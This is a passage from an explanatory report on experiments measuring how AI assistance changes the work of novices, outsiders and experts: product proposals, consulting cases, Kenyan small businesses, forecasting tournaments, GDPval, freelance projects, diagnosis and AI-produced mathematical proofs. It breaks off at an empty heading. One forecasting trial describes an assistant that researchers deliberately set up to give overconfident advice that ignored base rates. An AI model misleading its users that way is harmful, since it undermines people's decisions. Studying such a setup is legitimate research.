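*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in Organization Science in 2026, reports a much larger experiment that used teams as the benchmark. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble took part in one-day workshops where they had to come up with a new product, package or way of selling for their own part of the business. At this early stage the company normally pairs someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in such a pair, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July workshop). Human experts who didn't know which condition a proposal came from scored its quality from 1 to 10.

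Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher (about 6%), and individuals with AI scored 0.37 higher (nearly 10%). One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI averaged only slightly more than individuals with AI, at 0.39, but they were the most likely to produce a top-tier proposal. About 15% of their proposals ranked in the best tenth, compared with 8% for individuals with AI and 6% for individuals without it.

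Without AI, research staff working alone tended to propose technical solutions, while commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. With AI, the experts rated the two professions' proposals as about equally technical, with no loss of quality.

A large share of AI users kept more than 75% of the tool's sentences in their final proposals, so some of the balance in those proposals may come from GPT-4's own writing. The balance therefore doesn't establish that AI supplied each person with the other's expertise. This may not matter to the company, which gets a balanced proposal either way, but it matters to the person who has to defend the half that lies outside their field.

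The researchers also separated people who regularly developed new products from those who rarely did. When people worked alone without AI, the regulars scored 0.01 standard deviations and the others −0.01. Working alone with AI, people who rarely developed products scored about 0.32 standard deviations above the baseline, the same as pairs without AI that included someone who did so regularly. The researchers take this as a sign that AI can substitute for the expertise of a more experienced colleague, but the solo scores without AI show almost no difference in quality for AI to make up. Perhaps experience doesn't help much with thinking up early ideas in a day, or perhaps a score out of 10 for a written proposal doesn't capture what experience adds.

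Experience might help people choose between ideas. Everyone had to produce five ideas and develop one of them. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about half the time, and people with AI did so about 37% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. AI users still wrote better proposals because all five of their ideas were better. They were also less likely than the control group to expect to place in the top tenth, so AI did not make people overconfident in this experiment.

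The outsiders also may not have been working far outside their expertise. Participants had typically worked at the company for ten years or more and were solving problems in their own business units. A razor engineer proposing a marketing campaign for razors has much less to learn than a gym manager attempting statistics. Nobody built the products, so the experiment measures only how experts judged the proposals on paper.

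### Work done by hand

All of this work took place on a screen, where the AI could produce most of the final product. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested hands-on skill instead. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a working biology laboratory. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody had human guidance on the tasks.

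Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It had no group of trained laboratory workers, so it didn't measure how far the novices were from specialists. But nearly all the people with AI failed to finish, even though their models were more than a year newer than those used in the BCG experiment. This is consistent with the experience of the scientists who tried to build the TEA laser from journal articles.

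### Where outsiders caught up

Vendraminelli and colleagues found that AI helps outsiders more with conceiving a piece of work than with executing it. That fits the IG results well, but not the BCG results. At BCG, ChatGPT closed most of the gap with specialists in writing code, which is execution. The largest gap remained in the prediction task, where consultants had to decide what "predictable" meant and how to measure it.

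The results of both experiments seem to depend on how much of the standard for good work had already been written down. IG's outlines followed a template, so an outsider could see whether the parts were there. BCG's coding task came with rules for cleaning the data. There were no comparable rules for choosing a measure of predictability or deciding which of the AI's sales phrases to keep. In Rand's article, Edward McFowland III, one of the IG researchers, gives a similar reason for the success with outlines, though he applies it only to the two stages of writing.

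When no one has written the standard down, people have to supply it from what they already know, so knowledge distance matters. IG's marketers could do this, but its technologists could not. The extra gain that competent coders got on BCG's prediction task is weak evidence for the same point. OECD's *Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (2025) draws a compatible lesson from the wider experimental literature, that gains depend on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the output.

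Candelon and Bojinov advise companies to map the knowledge distance between their departments before moving people around, but it is not obvious how a company would do that. The IG researchers sorted people by job title, which gives three points on a scale at one firm, and a job title may be a poor guide to what someone knows. For example, some of BCG's consultants could already code, and with ChatGPT they came within 5 points of the data scientists on two of the three tasks.

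The age of the models also limits these results. The experiments at BCG, IG and Procter & Gamble all date from 2024. Wiles and colleagues chose problems that GPT-4 could not solve alone, but a late-2026 agent would almost certainly clean and merge those two files without help. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a test from October 2026, gave experts and outsiders the same data science task and the same agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 20 participants, the test is too small to establish parity.

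Better models should help outsiders most when a specialist has already decided what a good answer looks like, because the model then only has to produce it. The gym manager's question didn't meet this condition because nobody had decided which members to compare.

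## Experiments on strategy, business advice and forecasting

A statistician could have found the right answer to the gym manager's question, but strategic questions, such as which market to enter or which product to drop, often have no answer that anyone can look up. The people in charge may disagree about the goal, as when a founder wants growth and her bank wants steady repayments. Results take months or years, and by then much else has changed. A good decision can also turn out badly. A bet with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten, even when taking it was wise, and someone who sees only the loss can't tell whether the decision was a mistake.

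The same difficulties stop people from learning, so the human benchmark may be weak too. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about experts' intuition, published a joint paper concluding that it can be trusted only if the environment contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had long practice with feedback that teaches those cues. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick individual shares or make long-range political forecasts mostly don't. Kahneman and Klein added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

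Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected roughly 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. He reported in 2005 that their forecasts were, on average, barely better than chance and less accurate than simple rules such as "the current trend will continue". Specialists in a subject were hardly more accurate about it than well-informed people from other fields.

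Tetlock's later tournaments found a small group of people, known as superforecasters, with unusually accurate records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters with subject experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Both groups made their forecasts in 2022 and were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. An outsider who matches the experts at this kind of forecasting has therefore achieved less than one who matches a statistician at statistics.

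Business decisions vary a lot in how much feedback follows. A shopkeeper who changes a price sees the effect on sales within days, whereas a chief executive who makes one big acquisition in a decade gets almost no feedback.

### The shoe and the brand

When there is no answer key, researchers can invent a business case that has a right answer. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, using a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group, a year before the firm's data science experiment. They introduced the term "capability frontier" and called the frontier "jagged" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

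The 758 participants were consultants near the start of their careers doing their usual kind of work, so the experiment did not test outsiders. Each first completed a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. About half of the consultants got a product task that GPT-4 could do well, and the rest got a business case that it could not.

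The product task was to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch in 18 steps, including a list of ten ideas, a press release and a memo to motivate staff. Business students graded the answers from 1 to 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also had the prompting advice averaged 5.9. AI users completed more of the steps and reached the last one about 20 minutes sooner. People trained in shoe design later regraded the work and found slightly larger gains. But when they scored individual ideas for creativity alone, the gain was 12% to 14%, less than half the gain in the original grades.

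Weaker consultants seemed to benefit most. Among AI users, those in the bottom half on the first task improved by 31% and those in the top half by 11%, according to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. But these figures compare people's scores with their own earlier scores on a different task. Some of the bottom half had presumably just done badly on the first task and would have improved somewhat without AI. Across all the groups, consultants who scored a point higher on the first task scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, so the first task was a rough measure of skill. AI probably did narrow the gap between weaker and stronger consultants, but the difference between 31% and 11% likely overstates how much.

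The business case was based on the kind of exercise the firm uses in job interviews. Consultants received a company's figures in a spreadsheet, along with notes from interviews with insiders, and had to tell the chief executive which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed how to read it. The researchers adjusted the case until GPT-4, given the instructions and all the files, reached the wrong conclusion, while a careful consultant could still reach the right one.

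| Business case | Right answer | Time taken | Coherence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with prompting advice | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Access to AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from about 15% to 35%. The prompting advice may have increased errors further, though chance could explain the gap between the two AI groups. GPT-4 got the case wrong when it had all the files, so the 65% of AI users who got it right must have overruled it, steered it or worked around it. Many of the other AI users could probably have solved the case without it.

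The last column of the table shows why a manager might not notice a wrong recommendation. Other consultants and business students scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and sound structure, and AI raised those scores whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers from AI users scored around 7, while right answers from people without AI averaged 6, so good writing was no help in spotting the error. Because GPT-4's mistake was in what it had taken from the files, it could write a well-organised argument for the wrong brand as easily as for the right one. The scores don't prove that a partner who knew the client would have been fooled, because the researchers had not told the graders which brand was correct or asked them to work it out.

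The 19-point drop in accuracy shows that people can do worse with an unreliable tool than with none, even in their own field and with their bonuses partly at stake. It is a poor estimate of how often AI misleads consultants, though, because the researchers tested only one such case and designed it so that one particular model would fail.

BCG found that people did best on the product task when they did not try to improve GPT-4's output, but consultants who accepted its conclusion on the business case failed. Consultants therefore need to know which kind of task they are facing before they decide how much to change GPT-4's output, but both tasks looked like ordinary consulting.

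### Advice to Kenyan businesses

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured real revenue and profit rather than performance on an invented case with a built-in answer. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms, fast-food stands and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Half got an assistant built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp, and it answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other half got standard business guides, which earlier research had found people rarely read.

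The researchers surveyed the owners three times before the experiment and four times in the two months after it began. They detected no average effect of the assistant on an index of revenue and profit. The estimate was 0.05 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from −0.06 to 0.16.

The average combined opposite results for weaker and stronger businesses, a split the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Owners whose businesses had been below the median did worse with the assistant than similar owners without it, by 0.09 standard deviations, or about 8%. Owners above the median did better by 0.19 standard deviations, or about 15%. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the uncertainty range for the gain just includes zero. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10%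 and that high performers "may have benefited" by over 15%. The assistant amplified existing differences in performance, the opposite of what happened in the shoe experiment.

The chat logs don't support the obvious explanation that stronger owners asked better questions. Stronger and weaker owners sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics. A program the researchers trained to tell the two groups apart did no better than guessing, whether it used the owners' messages or the assistant's replies.

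The average owner received about two dozen suggestions, and weaker and stronger owners differed in which ones they acted on. In surveys about recent changes to their businesses, 39% of weaker owners without the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, and having the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. Stronger owners with the assistant described changes more specific to their trade. One found another source of power for blackouts, another introduced a car-wash detergent that customers wanted, and a third started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

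A discount that sounds sensible can reduce profit. Suppose a kiosk owner buys an item for 80 shillings and sells 100 a week at 100 shillings each, for a weekly profit of 2,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 90, she makes 10 shillings on each sale and has to sell 200 a week to earn the same profit. She might manage that beside a busy bus stop, but not on a street where everyone who wants the item already buys it from her. The assistant can take her location into account only if she mentions it.

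This account of the split is plausible, but Otis and colleagues worked it out after seeing the results. In an earlier draft, from February 2024, they attributed the split to weaker owners asking for help with harder problems, an explanation they dropped from later versions. The evidence on what owners did comes from counting words in short survey answers, so it can't show whether the discounts caused the losses.

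David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School, "You need expertise as a complement to AI access." The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the researchers sorted owners by revenue and profit, not by what they knew. An owner may be above the median because she has a good location or family money. Owners with more cash can also survive a failed idea, and the HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* mentions that firms in emerging markets often have fewer resources to absorb mistakes. Expertise and cash could both matter. Training would help an owner who can't tell good advice from bad, and a small loan would help one who can't afford to experiment.

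Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, try to reconcile the Kenyan result with the one from the shoe task. They propose that the effect of AI depends on "judgement burden", the expertise users need to tell good AI output from bad. Like Crowston and Bolici, they expect levelling when this burden is light, as when someone else has checked the output, and amplification when it is heavy. The idea fits both experiments, but they devised it knowing both results.

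They ran their own test in a first-year economics course at a British university, where a tutor checked AI-written study materials before students saw them. About three-quarters of the average gain in marks came from the weakest fifth of the class. But no students received unchecked materials, so weaker students may have gained simply because they had more to study from.

### Executives and the price of Nvidia

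A forecast is easier to grade than a strategy because the event either happens or doesn't. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Half then discussed the forecast in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone revised their forecast.

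The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the people who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, it turned out that the ChatGPT users' revisions had made their forecasts less accurate and the discussion groups' revisions had made theirs more accurate.

The accuracy result is much weaker than it appears, because all 300 participants forecast the same number. ChatGPT made its users more optimistic, and Nvidia's share price then turned out low enough that this optimism made their forecasts less accurate. If the shares had soared that month, ChatGPT would have appeared to improve accuracy. Testing whether it makes executives worse at forecasting would require forecasts for many companies over many months, including some in which prices rose more than people expected.

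The change in confidence doesn't depend on what the price did. Executives were more likely to give forecasts with decimals after consulting ChatGPT and less likely to after talking to colleagues. The researchers took decimals as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, since someone might copy a figure with decimals from the screen. Still, the result is what one would expect if colleagues voice doubts and a chatbot gives a detailed, assured answer. It differs from the result at Procter & Gamble, where AI users were less likely than others to expect a top score. ChatGPT also had no live market data in this experiment, so its answers couldn't take recent news into account.

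### AI help with world events

In a 2024 trial, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six quantities. Some used one of two versions of an assistant built on GPT-4. One version followed superforecasters' methods. The researchers had told the other to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A comparison group used an older model that gave no numerical forecasts.

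People who used either GPT-4 assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than the comparison group. Surprisingly, the assistant that gave bad advice helped about as much as the one that gave good advice. Perhaps people benefited from having any estimate to challenge, or perhaps six questions were too few to detect a difference between the assistants. The trial found no consistent evidence that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones.

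### AI forecasters against the best people

Since then, much of the interest has moved from AI that helps human forecasters to AI that forecasts alone. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process, with instructions on what to look up and when to split the work into parts. The user types a question and waits for the program to return a probability.

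The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² = 0.09, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In 2023, single models did much worse than human forecasters. A year later, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026), the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically indistinguishable from those of a crowd of 925 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) reports that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better). The institute runs ForecastBench, a test that keeps adding new questions, and it projected that AI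 would catch up in late 2026. In spring 2026 superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

That July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, which suits systems that can look up a lot of historical data. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster on these questions as well.

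Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Since then, the institute has used a statistical adjustment to compare new AI systems answering new questions with people who answered old ones. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells superforecasters' work, but the institute agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect a new round of human forecasts in autumn 2026.

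On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August 2026, human or machine, had reliably beaten that price. A program that copied it would have ranked with the best. A tie between Cassi's system and the superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence of equal skill, since both may have added little to the information already in the price.

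Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season, which avoids comparing AI systems with old human forecasts. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer cup in August. De Neufville, who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI systems couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

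The most recent comparison, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026), matches a team of ten professionals against a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
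| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. The best individual people are still slightly ahead, and four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Together with ForecastBench, these results suggest that the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human ones on questions of this kind, and far more accurate than a typical pundit is likely to be, judging by the political experts in Tetlock's original study.

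Someone with no forecasting skill can therefore get a forecast close to the best available if they pick the right system. The choice matters, because a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. It is easier to choose well in forecasting than in most fields because Metaculus publishes the scores. A user who can't judge a single forecast can still see which systems have been right in the past. The Kenyan owners had no such record for the advice they received.

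One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference, so the public tournaments are better evidence.

### Old models or missing judgement

The failures in the BCG and Kenyan experiments may have occurred because strategy needs a kind of human judgement that AI can't supply, or simply because GPT-4 in 2023 wasn't good enough.

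For the business case, the second reading is much more convincing. The researchers chose the case because that model failed it, and it failed by missing clues in the interview notes it was given. Models have since become far better at combining information from several files, and AI working alone now completes much longer professional assignments. AI has also improved at forecasting. The professionals' lead over the bots looked solid in mid-2025 but had nearly disappeared within about a year.

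The Kenyan result is harder to attribute to the model's age. The assistant had only the information each owner typed, in an average of 17 messages, and even a perfect reasoner couldn't account for a nearby competitor the owner hadn't mentioned. A newer assistant could do better by asking about nearby competitors, or by reading the accounts before suggesting a discount. Holtz thinks the experiment was "just a few tweaks away" from helping the great majority of owners, and mentions some evidence that human coaches can help fill the gap. If he is right, weaker owners may need a better-informed adviser more than expertise of their own.

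Success at forecasting also carries over to strategy only in part. Tournament forecasters are given a question, a deadline and the criteria for judging the outcome, whereas a business owner has to decide what to ask. She also needs to know what would happen under each of her options, but forecasts for the options she doesn't try can't be scored. If the founder wants growth and the bank wants its money back, a more accurate forecast may show them what they would give up under each plan without settling whose goal should take priority.

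None of this means the human in charge is good at the part of the work left to her. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a car-wash owner who watches customers react every day probably has intuitions worth trusting, but an executive planning a once-in-a-decade merger may not. A useful test would repeat the Kenyan experiment with a late-2026 agent that can read each shop's accounts and ask its own questions. It should also measure owners' knowledge of their trade separately from their earnings. If the owners who know least still lose money by taking the agent's advice, then the main problem was not that GPT-4 was an older model.

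## AI alone compared with experts, and with experts who use it

In nearly every workplace experiment so far, a person used AI to produce the finished work, so the scores don't show how much the person contributed. If an AI system alone equals a specialist at some task, a novice can match the specialist by passing on the request and sending back the result. It is then unclear whether any person, expert or not, improves the AI's work. Testing this requires separate scores for the AI, the expert, and the expert using the AI.

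### Tasks with a complete brief

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built by OpenAI, compares AI with specialists in 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants, mechanical engineers, nurses and concierges. These occupations have high total wages, involve mostly computer work, and come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. The average task takes a specialist seven hours.

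For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared the specialist's product with AI versions without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess, since Grok's output occasionally included its name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, so many comparisons were probably close or a matter of taste.

In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with specialists. This measure counts ties in the AI's favour, so parity is somewhat above 50%. For example, two equally good specialists who tied on a fifth of tasks would each win or tie 60% of the time. The best model was therefore a little below the specialists in these first results.

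The top model's rate of matching or beating professionals soon rose to roughly 74%, according to an update by Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) for a 2026 conference. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for the new model, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By this measure GPT‑5.5 is well past parity, since graders preferred the professional's work in only about 15% of comparisons.

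Later scores mostly rank models against each other. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives Elo ratings, as in chess, from a version of GDPval adapted by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 rated 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer model would win about 81% of comparisons between them. But newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol in September. Astra took 24 turns per task, while Sol took 45.

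Appearance may account for some of the AI's success. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that over 80% of the products were PDFs, spreadsheets and similar files, and that Claude Opus 4.1 was still far behind people on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points with a general prompt to check its work and look at the pages it produced. The prompt removed stray black squares from more than half of its PDFs. OpenAI also published the 220 tasks in 2025, so developers may since have trained models on them or on close imitations.

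GDPval's biggest limit is that OpenAI excluded physical work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, private personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people. A specialist has already framed each problem, and the request contains everything the worker needs to know. Models did worse when the researchers removed some of that context. An outsider who receives a specialist's brief could probably hand in GPT-5.5's answer and match the specialist on most of these tasks. GDPval doesn't test an outsider who has to write the brief, as the gym manager did.

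The scores are also only loosely related to how much people use the models. OpenAI's economists compared GPT-5.6's gains on GDPval with the growth in business customers' use of advanced models across 19 kinds of department and found a correlation of 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could be due to chance.

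A tool that usually produces acceptable work saves a specialist time on average, even though some of its drafts fail. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who asks for a draft, reviews it, and does the job herself if it isn't good enough. Suppose the job takes seven hours and the review takes one. If half of the drafts are acceptable, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, and if 85% are, she spends about two. A novice can't follow this procedure, because she can't tell which drafts to reject or do the job herself.

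### Whole projects

Freelance work is a harder test because clients want something they can use. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent in October 2025 met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

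That was within weeks of the first GDPval results, when the best model was winning or tying nearly half of its comparisons. The projects were longer, and some, such as animation and architectural drawing, also required a worker to look closely at the result. Many of the agents' failures were corrupt files, missing parts or plainly amateurish work. The standard was also different. A client who needs a building plan can't use one that is 90% finished, whereas a GDPval grader might still prefer a report with a small gap.

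GDPval scores rose from 48% to 85% in about seven months, so a score from October 2025 is a poor guide to late 2026. Results are mixed on more recent tests of long or difficult work. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows in 55 fields, OpenAI reported about 53% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, up from 47% for GPT-5.5. On OpenAI's internal set of management consulting tasks, the score rose from 31% to 43%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) contains much harder tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12% on them in early November. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month, though they rated it bad at software engineering.

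These low scores show that an outsider can't assume a model that does a day's work well will also do the hardest work in the same profession. People wouldn't necessarily score higher, though. Researchers make such tests hard so that models have room to improve, and a typical lawyer might fail many of the legal tasks too.

### When the pair does worse than the AI

It seems obvious that an expert with AI should do at least as well as either alone. She can take the AI's answer when it is better and ignore it otherwise. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments to test this, and the pairs usually fell short. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise the results, which are in standard deviations:

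| Performance of people using AI | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Compared with people alone, where people beat the AI | +0.46 |
| Compared with the AI alone, where the AI beat people | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but where the AI was already better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone on decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

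A made-up case shows why this happens. Suppose a doctor alone diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly and an AI system diagnoses 90. Both are right about 68 patients, only the AI is right about 22, only the doctor is right about 7, and both are wrong about 3. When the doctor sees the AI's answers, she has to choose between her diagnosis and the AI's in the 29 cases where only one of them is right. If she does no better than a coin toss, she ends up with about 82 correct diagnoses, which is more than her own 75 but fewer than the AI's 90. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in at least 23 of the 29. This is a version of the error-review formula's condition that a reviewer must fix more errors than she introduces.

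If the numbers are reversed, so that the doctor gets 90 right alone and the AI 75, she can get 90 by trusting herself, and she gains whenever the AI alerts her to something she missed. People tend to start from their own judgement, which works well when they are more accurate than the AI. But radiologists in a 2023 experiment that Margondai and colleagues describe were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight.

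Most of the 106 experiments used older and simpler systems than today's, and their results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The pattern is still worrying for specialists, because human involvement lowered performance on tasks where AI alone outperformed people, and models overtake people at more tasks as they improve.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

In a trial published in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 alone scored higher than doctors on diagnostic cases, whether or not the doctors could use it. They gave 50 doctors up to six written cases, based on real patients, and asked for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources. Other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4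 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The doctors with GPT-4 had access to a system that could score much higher than they did, but it barely improved their scores. This may be partly because the researchers wrote GPT-4's prompt carefully and gave it the whole case, while the doctors got no training in how to use it. If so, someone with the researchers' prompt but no medical knowledge could have outscored most of the doctors.

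In a second trial by many of the same researchers, published in 2025, 92 doctors described how they would manage a patient's care, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as identifying the disease. This time, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, so there was still no sign that the doctors added anything to its answers.

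Margondai and colleagues also describe a Microsoft study that found a larger gap. Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged 20%. The researchers chose generalists and barred them from searching the internet or asking colleagues, which generalists would normally do when a case baffled them.

In both of the GPT-4 trials, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant details. A doctor in a clinic has to decide what to ask, notice that the patient is breathless, and get them to mention the pills they bought abroad. The trials are good evidence that a doctor may add little once the case is written up, but they have little bearing on the work of gathering that information.

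### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics in the autumn of 2026 is the extreme case, because AI solved problems that no expert had been able to solve. Experts still played a part, to widely varying degrees.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's contribution was to choose a direction early on, which took a professional mathematician.

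Two experts, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, improved on a proof that an internal Anthropic model had produced alone. The model had refuted two assumptions that computer scientists had long relied on. The first was that no method could find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers in substantially fewer than about *n*² steps. The second set a similar limit of about *n*³ steps for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's paper, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), simplifies and strengthens the model's proof, bringing the exponents down to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

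OpenAI's experts did much less on each problem. In October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made headway on roughly 9% of them. Although an amateur could have pasted in the same prompts, mathematicians had already found the problems, stated them precisely and judged them worth solving, much as GDPval's professionals had written the briefs.

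The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. An amateur with 722 manuscripts would have had little chance of spotting it. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, but someone has to read the argument in the rest.

Alpöge's proof came with 17 million lines of such code, written in a language called Lean. The Lean program confirms that every step follows from the ones before, and the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release. A person still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about, but that only requires reading a short statement and its definitions. A user who can't follow any of the proof can then be sure that it is correct, because a program has checked it.

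Most professional work has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean. No program can certify that a contract will protect a client in an unforeseen dispute, or that a company has picked the right brand to promote. Software comes closer because developers can run tests, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Lean could have confirmed the arithmetic in the gym manager's report, but not her choice of comparison. Success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence about what AI can work out alone, but weaker evidence that a novice can safely use the results in a field where checking takes an expert.

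### Right once and right every time

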